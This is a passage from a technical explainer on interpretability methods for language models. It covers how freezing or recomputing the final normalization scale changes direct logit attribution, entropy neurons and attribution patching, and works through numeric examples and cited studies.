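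First tokens may also add to the error. Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 models the first token's norm jumps in the early layers and returns to an ordinary size in the last ones. Suppose an early head wrote a vector of length 3,000 there, a late component cancelled it, and the final stream has a length of 300. Subtracting only the head's output from the final stream leaves the cancelling vector behind, so the scale becomes about ten times larger. The direct effect computed with this new scale is less realistic than the one computed with the recorded scale, because the late component would probably not have written the cancelling vector without the head's output. Only one token in 512 is a first token, but such large values could still affect an average.

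### Whether the ranking survives

Many studies use direct logit attribution only to find the most important heads. They need the right order more than the right sizes, and an error of half the effect doesn't necessarily change the order. If $f$ is a head's frozen share, its removal effect is

$$\frac{s}{s'}\,f - F\left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)$$

If removing each head shrank the scale by the same fraction, $s/s'$ would be the same for all of them. The formula would then multiply every share by the same positive number and subtract the same constant, which can't change their order. For example, if the logit is 10 and three heads have frozen shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, each with $s/s' = 1.01$, their removal effects are 0.405, 0.203 and 0.001. The NMAE is 48%, almost the same as in GPT-2 Small, but the ranking is unchanged.

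The order changes when heads with similar shares affect the scale differently. If one head has a share of 0.30 and $s/s' = 1.02$, its removal effect is about 0.11. Another head with a share of 0.25 and no effect on the scale has a removal effect of 0.25, so it ranks above the first by removal effect. Heads far apart in the ranking are less likely to switch order than close neighbours, and the sign of a small share is less reliable than the sign of a large one. Components that work mainly by changing the scale are exceptions, because they can have a near-zero share and a large removal effect.

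The evidence from real models is limited. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* found that the two kinds of measurement agreed for the three most important neurons in one MLP, and that the agreement held when the researchers added the neurons' effects together. The agreement was about which tokens a neuron promotes, so it isn't evidence about how neurons or heads rank against each other. The patching also used replacement values from other prompts, not zeros, so the scale alone doesn't explain the difference in magnitude between the two methods.

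*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the Chinchilla language model, used frozen shares to select 45 components and then measured each one's total effect by activation patching. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. These results don't isolate the effect of freezing the scale on the ranking, because a total effect also includes everything that later components do in response, including compensation for the missing output.

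The lack of proportionality in Baroni and colleagues' data also doesn't establish whether freezing the scale changes the ranking of heads, because subtracting the same amount from every head's share would break proportionality but leave the order unchanged. A direct test would be to rank the same heads by frozen share and by recomputed direct effect for each prompt, then count how many of the top ten or so change places.

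### Recomputing the final normalization

Researchers can calculate the direct effect from the saved final stream by subtracting a component's output and applying the normalization and the unembedding again. Doing this for all the logits requires one extra unembedding per component. In GPT-2 Small, an unembedding takes about 39 million multiplications (768 entries times 50,257 tokens), so testing all 144 heads takes about 5.6 billion per token of text. Calculating the effect on one logit or one logit difference takes far fewer, because the frozen share and the new scale already determine the answer. The full unembedding is necessary only for quantities that depend on the whole vocabulary, such as a probability or the loss.

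Another option is to replace the component's output with its mean over a dataset instead of subtracting all of it. This keeps the part that the component writes on every prompt, so the result reflects what it did differently on this one. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* calculates these means separately for each position so that first tokens don't distort the means at other positions.

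When the baseline is a mean $\bar{c}$, the matching frozen quantity is $u \cdot (c - \bar{c})/s$. The difference between the recomputed effect and the ordinary share $u \cdot c/s$ would include the change of baseline as well as the error from freezing.

Replacing a component with its mean may change the scale less than removing it, but this doesn't necessarily make the frozen estimate more accurate. In the earlier worked example, $a = (3,0,0,0)$ and $b = (0,4,0,0)$, with a readout of $(1,1,0,0)$ and an output of 2.8. Removing $a$ has an effect of 0.8, while the frozen estimate is 1.2. If the mean of $a$ is $(2,0,0,0)$, replacing $a$ with it gives a stream of $(2,4,0,0)$, a scale of 2.24 and an output of 2.68. The recomputed effect is 0.12, while the frozen estimate is $1/2.5 = 0.4$. The absolute error is smaller than for removal, 0.28 instead of 0.4, but the frozen estimate is now more than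 three times the true effect instead of 1.5 times.

If researchers recompute the scale, the effects no longer add up to the logit, as in the worked example. To learn the effect of a group of heads, they therefore have to subtract all their outputs together.

Removing components one after another gives effects that add up to the total, but each effect depends on the order of removal. Removing $a$ first gives 0.8 for $a$ and 2.0 for $b$, and removing $b$ first swaps these values. Averaging over all orders gives each component 1.4, its Shapley value, which is a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors. With 144 heads, there are too many orders to compute the average exactly, so in practice researchers would have to sample orders at random.

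Recomputing the scale corrects only the error that comes from freezing it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al.) describes a different problem in a four-layer transformer, where some heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. If an early head adds 3 to a logit and a later head erases its output, the attributions are $+3$ and $-3$. Both are exact shares of the final stream, but the early head appears to strongly support a token that it did nothing to promote. The recomputed direct effect has the same problem, because it removes the early head's output but keeps the later head's.

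A direct measure also leaves out much of the effect of early heads, because that effect passes through later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* reports a bias in its direct scores for early-layer heads and addresses it with a variant based on the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear map from each layer's stream to the final prediction.

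## Components that act by changing the scale

A component can change every logit and still have a frozen share of zero. With the stream $r = (3,4,0,0)$ from the worked example and the readout changed to $u = (1,0,0,0)$, the scale is 2.5 and the output is $3/2.5 = 1.2$. The component $b = (0,4,0,0)$ is zero in the first entry, so its frozen share is 0. Removing it leaves $(3,0,0,0)$, which lowers the scale to 1.5 and raises the output to $3/1.5 = 2.0$.

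Removing $b$ has the same effect on every logit whose readout ignores $b$, multiplying it by $2.5/1.5$, or about 1.67. This keeps the logits in the same order (apart from the bias $\beta$, which the scale doesn't divide), but it changes the probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 2, the softmax gives the likelier one a probability of 88%. A component that raises the scale by 25% shrinks the difference to 1.6 and that probability to 83%.

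### Separating the rescaling effect

To count this kind of influence, we can split the removal effect into two terms:

$$\text{removal effect} = \underbrace{\frac{u \cdot c}{s}}_{\text{frozen share}} + \underbrace{u \cdot (r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)}_{\text{rescaling effect}}$$

For $b$, the frozen share is 0 and the rescaling effect is $3 \times (1/2.5 - 1/1.5) = -0.8$. The split rearranges the earlier gap formula, so we can compute it from only the frozen shares and the new scale $s'$.

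Averages over many prompts should use absolute values. The rescaling effect changes sign with the output of the rest of the stream, so it can average to zero even when the component strongly affects every prompt. The effect is also hard to see in a logit difference near zero, which stays near zero when multiplied by 1.67. For these components, it is better to track the loss or the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

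The split depends on the order of the two steps. With the original readout $(1,1,0,0)$, the removal effect of $a = (3,0,0,0)$ divides into 1.2 and $-0.4$ because the formula removes $a$'s own contribution at the old scale and then changes the scale. In the opposite order, the two terms are $3/2 = 1.5$ and $7 \times (1/2.5 - 1/2) = -0.7$. Both versions sum to 0.8. The order makes no difference for a component orthogonal to the readout, since its own contribution is zero at any scale. Its frozen share is therefore also zero and misses the entire removal effect.

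### Dividing the squared scale among components

A second calculation shows where the scale itself comes from. Since $r$ is the sum of the components, its squared length is the sum of their inner products with $r$:

$$s^2 = \frac{r \cdot r}{n} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot r}{n}$$

In the example, $a$ accounts for $9/4 = 2.25$ and $b$ for $16/4 = 4$, which add up to 6.25. For LayerNorm, the vectors have to be centred first, and $\epsilon$ has its own entry. These amounts don't depend on the readout, so one calculation per token covers the whole vocabulary. The amount for a group of neurons is the sum of the neurons' amounts.

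Dividing $s^2$ among the components correctly predicts how small adjustments affect the scale. Making a component 1% stronger raises the scale by 1% times that component's fraction of $s^2$.

It doesn't predict the effect of a removal. Removing $c$ lowers the squared scale by twice its amount minus $\|c\|^2/n$, which equals the amount itself only if $c$ is at right angles to the rest of the stream. The table shows what happens when it is not:

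| Two components | Squared scale | First component's amount | Squared scale without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0,0)$ | 6.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0,0)$ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $(5,0,0,0)$ and $(-4,0,0,0)$ | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4 |

In the second row, the components overlap, so removing either one lowers the squared scale by 3, although each accounts for only 2. In the third row, they largely cancel. The first component accounts for five times the total, yet removing it makes the scale four times larger. Real models contain pairs like this, such as the early component that writes a huge vector at the first token and the late one that erases it. Treating the pair as a single component gives a more sensible figure, 0.25.

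A component can also receive a large amount in the division without acting mainly through the scale. With the readout $(0,1,0,0)$, $b$ still accounts for 4 of the 6.25, but it supplies the whole output directly. The division is useful for finding candidates, and splitting their removal effects then shows how much of their influence is rescaling.

### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest case in real models in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They studied a small group of neurons in the last MLP that have unusually large output weights but shift all the logits by nearly the same amount, which has little effect on the probabilities. Training normally penalizes large weights, so they inferred that these neurons must be useful in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activations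 changed the entropy of the output more than increasing the activations of other neurons did.

This happens because of the unembedding, which in GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition ranks directions by how strongly a matrix responds to them, and here it shows that about a dozen of the lowest-ranked directions have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. They are therefore close to the component $b$ in the example, since their output is nearly orthogonal to the readout for every token in the vocabulary.

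To test whether the neurons work through the final LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in the model's loss. They call this change the total effect when the scale is recomputed and the direct effect when the scale is held at its original value. Their direct effect is therefore the frozen calculation, which differs from the direct effect defined earlier.

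One experiment compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the effect calculated with the normalization scale frozen did not differ significantly from the total effect. The two differed a lot for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the frozen calculation captured only a small fraction of the total.

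Stolfo and colleagues summarized the difference as one minus the ratio of the frozen effect to the total. For entropy neurons the result varied by model:

| Models | Share of the effect that depends on the scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | About 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | About 30–40% |

These percentages compare averages of absolute changes, so they are not strictly shares. If a neuron's own contribution raised the loss by 0.3 and its rescaling lowered it by 0.2, the total effect would be 0.1 and the formula would give $-200\%$. A low percentage can therefore mean either that the rescaling is weak or that the two effects oppose each other. Replacing an activation with its mean also keeps the average amount that the neuron adds to the scale, so the experiment measures only the effect of the neuron's variation from token to token.

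### What the frozen calculation misses about them

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model was predicting correctly and rose on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. The neuron therefore slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and reduces it on confident errors.

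The neuron's effect is largest in repeated text, where models become very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. This reduced output entropy by up to 70%. A similar intervention reduced it by up to 20% in ordinary text with repeated six-token phrases.

Part of the neuron's activation depends on an attention head in layer 5 that helps the model continue repeated sequences. When Stolfo and colleagues forced that head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation in the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. So the head promotes the token it copies, but it also helps lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Direct logit attribution can register the promotion but misses the effect on confidence, because that effect passes through a later neuron whose own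 frozen share is close to zero.

Tracing contributions back through the layers doesn't solve this problem if the trace starts from shares computed with a frozen scale. *Every Component Is a Lookup* divides the target logit among the components using the recorded final scale, then passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that fed it, so a neuron with almost no credit passes almost none back. To check for misleading credit, the method compares each prompt with a control prompt that lacks the task. In GPT-2 Small, this comparison exposed first-layer components that received high credit on both prompts, much like a bias term. It wouldn't expose an entropy neuron, because the neuron's credit would be near zero on both.

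A component can change the model's confidence without acting through the scale. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons can also change the entropy, but they do so by moving the logits directly, which a calculation with a frozen scale can capture. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires comparing the results with a frozen scale and with a recomputed one.

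### The same neurons in a model without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing the scale, they should stop working when the divisor is a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Medium using neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 of the last MLP, which have the highest ratio of weight norm to variation across the logits. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, this increased the loss for all three neurons, most for neuron 3144. In the version without LayerNorm, the effect disappeared.

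The neurons' effects were also much weaker in the control model, which had ordinary fine-tuning and kept its LayerNorm, so some of the drop between the original and the LayerNorm-free model probably comes from the extra training. Baroni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning slightly reduced the set of directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, but they didn't confirm this. Comparing the two fine-tuned models is fairer. Their unembeddings map almost the same directions to nearly zero and the neurons' weights look alike, but the neurons have an effect only in the model with LayerNorm.

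Replacing all three activations together in the original model reduced the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. This fits a mechanism that sharpens or flattens the whole distribution without changing the tokens' ranking. In the LayerNorm-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

Removing LayerNorm also left GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. (The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, probably a typo for 0.019, since the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) The loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this change. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three entropy neurons in the ordinarily fine-tuned model brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as the LayerNorm-free model's, but the two models' losses still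 differed by about 0.06. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

The evidence from GPT-2 XL is unclear. Baroni and colleagues describe it as an exception because disabling the top three neurons made the original model more confident. But the drop in entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means greater confidence, so the two results agree as worded. Their description may contain an error, so the XL result shouldn't count for or against the mechanism.

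### Evidence from newer models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for entropy neurons in the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families, using the size of the output weights and the variation across logits. It found that base models and versions with further training, such as training to follow instructions, largely shared the same entropy neurons, and that the shared neurons had very similar weights. For example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B had nine in common. The ratio of weight size to logit variation for these neurons differed between the two versions by only 0.0017 on average, compared with a typical value of 0.088.

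This suggests that ordinary post-training leaves these neurons in place, but the weights don't show how much a neuron affects the output through the scale. In the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models, for example, entropy neurons have the usual large weights and weak effect on the logits, but no influence on the output. A survey of weights can therefore produce a list of candidates, but each one still has to be tested with the scale frozen and with it recomputed.

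How common entropy neurons are may depend on how the model was trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The version with dropout had lower singular values in its unembedding, and the difference was greatest for roughly the ten smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons by giving them more directions to write into, but they did not count the neurons in either version. They measured the share of the effect that depends on the scale only in models from early 2024 or before, so the 80% figure may not apply to current ones.

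### Giving the scale its own credit

Some attribution methods treat the scale as a quantity that deserves credit. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, developed one for VMamba, an image classifier that isn't a transformer but does use LayerNorm. Their method explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference image. At each LayerNorm, it treats the normalized vector as the product of the centred vector and $1/s$. For a change from a reference stream $r_0$ with scale $s_0$ to the actual stream $r$, the rule comes to

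$$\Delta\text{output} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_0} + \frac{1}{s}\right) u \cdot (r - r_0)}_{\text{credit to the vector}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s_0}\right) u \cdot \frac{r_0 + r}{2}}_{\text{credit to the scale}}$$

The method then passes the scale's credit back to the inputs in proportion to how much each one changed the squared scale. In the opening example, if the reference is the stream without $b$, the vector gets 0 and the scale gets $-0.8$, all of which goes back to $b$. For $a$ with the original readout, the vector gets 1.35 and the scale gets $-0.55$, halfway between the values from the two orders of removal.

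The result depends heavily on the reference. With a stream of zeros as the reference and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the vector in the opening example gets a credit of about 475 and the scale gets about $-474$. The scale's credit is divided between $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 2.25 to 4, just as the squared scale is. The credits still sum to 1.2, but their sizes are meaningless because dividing by nearly zero has inflated them. Kakati and Puhan avoid a blank reference by averaging over four images of random noise.

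Kakati and Puhan tested their attributions by replacing pixels in order of supposed importance and tracking the model's output. Their method clearly outperformed MambaLRP, which holds the normalization scale constant, when the replacement was the average colour, but not when it was a blurred version of the image. MambaLRP also holds several other quantities constant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of giving credit to the scale. The study is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Kakati and Puhan also warn that credits that sum exactly to the output difference do not predict what happens when someone intervenes on part of the model.

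## Attribution patching and the gradient through the scale

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component contributes at the final normalization. To include its effects on later layers, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and runs the rest of the model. The model recomputes every later normalization scale, so the result includes the effects of changes in those scales, but each replacement takes a separate forward pass. Attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate the results of all the replacements. The estimates depend on whether that gradient includes how the scales change with the activations.

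### How attribution patching works

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method with a pair of prompts for GPT-2 Small. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store and the text ends with "John gave the bag to", so the next word should be "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to", so the answer becomes "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In activation patching, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run and measures how far the score moves towards its clean value.

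Attribution patching estimates this movement for every activation in four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run a backward pass from the corrupted prompt's score and save its gradient with respect to each activation.
4. For each activation, subtract the corrupted value from the clean value and take the dot product with the gradient.

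As a formula, with $F$ for the score and $a$ for the activation, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a F$$

The gradient is the slope of the score at the corrupted activation, so the estimate is exact if the slope is constant between the corrupted and clean activations. Kramár and colleagues use the method in the other direction, taking the gradient on the clean prompt and patching in corrupted activations. In both versions, the gradient and any frozen scale come from the run that receives the patch.

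Attribution patching takes much less compute than exact patching. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so exactly patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about twice the compute of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda puts the speedup at 30,000 times. Attribution patching's estimates are also additive, so the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, which isn't generally true of exact patches.

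### Why it works for heads but not for whole streams

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on this task and found that the estimates were good for head outputs, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside heads, and for most layer outputs. They were poor for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream at a token. The first MLP in GPT-2 Small seems to act largely as an extension of the token embedding. Because there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, Nanda doubts that the points on a straight line between two tokens' vectors mean anything.

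His explanation for the whole stream involves normalization. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and LayerNorm makes a change's effect depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, but patching the stream itself replaces everything at that token.

Nanda calls the division by the scale "a particularly thorny non-linearity". The Jacobian derived earlier shows that a gradient through the scale is zero for changes along the stream and treats changes at right angles to it as if the normalization were linear. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so the gradient usually captures most of the effect of a small patch.

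A whole-stream patch differs because it removes the old stream, which lies entirely in the direction where the gradient is zero. If $r$ is the old stream at the final normalization, $r'$ is the new one and $J$ is the Jacobian, then $J(r' - r) = Jr'$, because $Jr = 0$. Attribution patching therefore gives the same estimate for replacing the old stream as for adding the new stream to it.

Nanda expected attribution patching on the residual stream to work almost perfectly near the last layer, where little computation remains except the nearly linear step to the logits. He was surprised that it didn't, and blamed LayerNorm.

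His suggested fix is to treat the normalization scales as constants in the backward pass. He considers this principled if the model does not use normalization to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does. The entropy neurons described earlier do use normalization this way. In TransformerLens, the user can freeze the scales by replacing them with their saved values at the hook `hook_scale`, so no gradient passes through them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which freezes the attention pattern as well as the scale.

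The dot product of the final stream with its gradient shows which gradient the software has computed. It should be almost zero if the gradient includes the scale's response, and equal to the score without its bias terms if the scale is frozen.

### The sphere and the tangent plane

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues work out when freezing reduces the error. Their toy model only normalizes a vector $n$ to $n/\|n\|$, which is RMSNorm without learned weights, apart from a constant factor.

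Normalization moves every vector onto a sphere of radius 1. Suppose the clean vector has length 1. The ordinary gradient then projects the patched vector onto the plane tangent to the sphere at the clean vector. With a frozen scale, the patched vector is divided by the clean length, which is 1, so it is unchanged.

In the plane that contains both vectors, put the clean vector at $(1,0)$ and the patched vector at $(x,y)$. The ordinary gradient estimates the normalized result as $(1,y)$, and the frozen version estimates it as $(x,y)$. The distances from the true result are

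$$\epsilon_{\text{gradient}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - 2\,\frac{x+y^2}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{frozen}} = \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 1\right|$$

Patching to $(0,1)$ turns the vector by 90 degrees and keeps its length. The true result is $(0,1)$, which the frozen estimate matches exactly. The gradient's estimate is $(1,1)$, with an error of 1, because it still contains the old vector.

Patching to $(1.1,0)$ makes the vector 10% longer and keeps its direction. Normalization undoes the change, so the true result is $(1,0)$. The full gradient estimates this exactly, but freezing the scale gives $(1.1,0)$, an error of 0.1.

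The general rule is easier to see in terms of the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors and the ratio $R$ of the patched length to the clean length. Rearranging the two formulas shows that freezing has the smaller error when

$$|R-1|\,|\cos\theta| < 1 - \cos\theta$$

If the lengths match, $R-1$ is zero and freezing wins at any angle. Otherwise, the difference in length that it can tolerate depends on the angle:

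| Angle between the vectors | Freezing wins if the lengths differ by less than |
|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5% |
| 30° | 15% |
| 45° | 41% |
| 60° | 100% |

Kramár and colleagues state that freezing helps when the two vectors have the same norm or, leaving aside unusual cases with $x > 1$, when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. The formulas also give an exception for patched vectors that point away from the clean one and are more than three times as long. For example, patching to $(-4,0)$ gives an error of 2 for the gradient and 3 for freezing.

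For small patches, the gradient is usually more accurate than freezing the scale. Halving a small patch cuts the gradient's error to about a quarter, but generally only halves the error from freezing, because freezing gets the effect of any change along the stream wrong, however small the change. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing would generally be unhelpful for nearly all the components in their study, whose patches are small compared with the stream, but would probably help when patching whole streams. They didn't test this on a real model.

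By the earlier estimate, the scales of two unrelated prompts typically differ by about 4% at ordinary tokens. With that difference in length, freezing works better when the angle is more than about 16 degrees. Researchers can calculate both the angle and the length ratio from the saved streams, using centred vectors for LayerNorm.

### From distance to logits

The toy analysis measures the distance between normalized vectors, but most studies measure a logit difference, which depends only on the readout direction. For a whole-stream patch at the final normalization, we can work out the error in the score directly. Suppose we replace the stream of prompt B with that of prompt A. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the two prompts' scores without bias terms, and let $q = s_A/s_B$ be the ratio of their scales. Then

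$$\begin{aligned} \text{exact change} &= F_A - F_B \\ \text{frozen estimate} &= qF_A - F_B \\ \text{gradient estimate} &= q\,(F_A - F_B\cos\theta) \end{aligned}$$

Suppose the scales match and the patch changes the score from −3 to 3. The exact change and the frozen estimate are both 6. The gradient estimate is 5.95 if the streams are 10 degrees apart, 4.5 at 60 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. If the two answers are tied on prompt B, $F_B$ is zero and the frozen and gradient estimates are equal at any angle.

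The method with the smaller distance isn't always more accurate for the logit difference. When the angle is 10 degrees and the stream from prompt A is 10% longer, the gradient has the smaller distance. If the logit difference goes from 3 to 4, the gradient is also more accurate, estimating the change of 1 as 1.15, while freezing gives 1.4. But if the logit difference goes from −3 to 3, freezing is more accurate, estimating the change of 6 as 6.3, while the gradient gives 6.55. Swapping the names in the "John and Mary" prompts reverses the sign of the logit difference in this way, so freezing may be more accurate in those experiments at smaller angles than the table suggests.

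### A test without LayerNorm

If LayerNorm caused most of the error in whole-stream patching, removing it should make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the three versions of GPT-2 Small described earlier. They used 480 "John and Mary" prompts with different names, places and objects, and paired each with versions that had the names in other orders.

Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each of the twelve blocks and compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects of exact patches. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions, then subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Removing LayerNorm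 had not made attribution patching more accurate, and they concluded that the method's errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

Attention is one likely source of error. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so its gradient is near zero even when a full patch would change the weight a lot. In Pythia-12B, they recomputed the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and used the gradient only for the later steps. This recovered many important queries and keys that ordinary attribution patching had ranked too low.

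Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also locate most of the error in the layers after the patch. They measured curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But the network's response includes all the later normalizations, so this result doesn't separate their effect from that of attention and the MLPs.

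The test by Baroni and colleagues doesn't show that freezing the scale would fail in the original GPT-2. Freezing leaves the weights unchanged, but removing LayerNorm required further training, which could have made attention or the MLPs more nonlinear and cancelled any gain from the removal. A direct test would run attribution patching on the original model with and without frozen scales, and compare both sets of estimates with the results of exact patching.

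The choice of locations also matters, because every patched stream still had to pass through at least one attention layer and MLP. The test didn't include the stream after the last block, where the model without LayerNorm is linear up to the logits and attribution patching of a logit difference would be exact. The prompt pairs also differed only in their names. If their streams were just a few degrees apart and similar in length, LayerNorm would have caused little error. The result is therefore good evidence that LayerNorm doesn't cause most of the error on this task, but it doesn't rule out a larger role when the streams are further apart.

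### Following the scale along a path

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It moves the activation from its old value to its new one in steps, runs the model at each step and averages the gradients. The model recomputes the scales every time, so the average includes the way they change during the patch. For one activation going from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate with $m$ steps is

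$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_a F(a_k)$$

where the $a_k$ are points on the straight line between $a$ and $a'$. With enough steps, the estimate approaches the exact effect of patching that activation (provided the function is smooth along the line).

The worked example shows how much this can help. Its stream consists of $a = (3,0,0,0)$ and $b = (0,4,0,0)$, with a readout of $(1,1,0,0)$. Removing $b$ lowers the output from 2.8 to 2. These are the estimates from several methods:

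| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gradient through the scale | +0.19 |
| Frozen scale | −1.60 |
| Gradient with one second-order correction | −0.01 |
| Five steps, each with a second-order correction | −0.77 |
| Integrated gradients with five steps | −0.79 |
| Exact | −0.80 |

The integrated gradients value uses the gradient at the midpoint of each step. Using the endpoint nearer the full stream instead gives −0.52, so five steps are enough here only if the points are well chosen.

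Zhang and Wang's second-order corrections add half the curvature along the patch to the ordinary estimate, which takes one more backward pass per component. They also divide the size of this correction by the size of the ordinary estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. For $b$, the score is 1.04, which correctly marks the ordinary estimate as unreliable. Removing $b$ is such a large change that a single correction still leaves the estimate far from the exact value, but splitting the removal into five steps brings it close.

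Running a separate path for each component takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps with second-order corrections reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. On smaller models, the stepwise correction did better than integrated gradients in their most difficult test, even with less than a third of the compute.

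*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a version that needs less compute to score the connections between components, of which GPT-2 Small has 32,491. The method moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in five steps, so it can use the same five gradients for every connection. But this changes all the activations together, so each normalization has the scale computed for a blend of the two prompts, not the scale it would have after a single patch. Adding more steps therefore doesn't make the individual estimates approach the exact effects.

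The results fit this limitation. Across six tasks, the scores from this version correlated with exact patching at above 0.8, more strongly than those from ordinary attribution patching, but the errors weren't consistently smaller. Hanna and colleagues also used the scores to select circuits, small subsets of the model's connections meant to reproduce its behaviour on a task. These circuits reproduced it at least as well as those from ordinary attribution patching. So this version is useful for choosing which connections to study, but not for measuring exactly how much each one matters.

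### Choosing by patch size and angle

For head outputs, neurons and other small parts of the stream, keeping the gradient through the scale is the better default. Freezing the scale makes more sense for whole streams with similar norms and a wide angle between them. But there are few whole streams to patch, so exact patching is often practical. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 Small has 180 whole streams, counting one per token before each block, compared with more than 550,000 neuron activations.

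If the norms are very different, neither gradient is reliable. This can happen when a patch moves an ordinary vector into the first position, or the reverse. These cases need exact patching or a path with enough steps. A straight path can still be difficult when the two streams point in nearly opposite directions, because it passes close to zero, where a tiny change can rotate the normalized vector by a large angle.

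Nanda points out that when attribution patching only makes a shortlist, missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one, because exact patches can later remove the false positives. The gradient through the scale can miss a component like $b$, whose effect on the scale nearly cancels its contribution to the output. Freezing the scale would put $b$ on the list, but could miss a component that acts only through the scale. Running the backward pass both with and without freezing, then testing the top components from each list, guards against both mistakes and requires only one extra backward pass.

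Exact patches can also improve the estimates for untested components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample exactly, takes the median error and adjusts all the untested estimates by that amount. It uses the remaining compute to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute only on the largest estimates. Researchers can apply the correction without knowing whether the errors came from the scale or from something else.

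Speed can be another reason to freeze the scale. Kramár and colleagues note that, with the scale frozen, estimating one neuron's influence on another uses a fixed product of weights, divided by the recorded scale. Researchers can compute the product once and reuse it for every token. In GPT-2 Small, reusing it replaces a dot product over 768 entries with a single multiplication, but storing the products for all pairs of neurons in different layers takes about 11 times as much space as the MLP weights.

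A large difference between the frozen estimate and the ordinary one means the scale matters for that patch. Agreement between the two estimates doesn't guarantee that either is right. In the toy model, patching $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ adds a vector at right angles to the original, so both methods estimate the result as $(1,1)$. The true result is about $(0.71, 0.71)$, so both estimates are off by 0.41.

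## Backward passes that hold the scale constant

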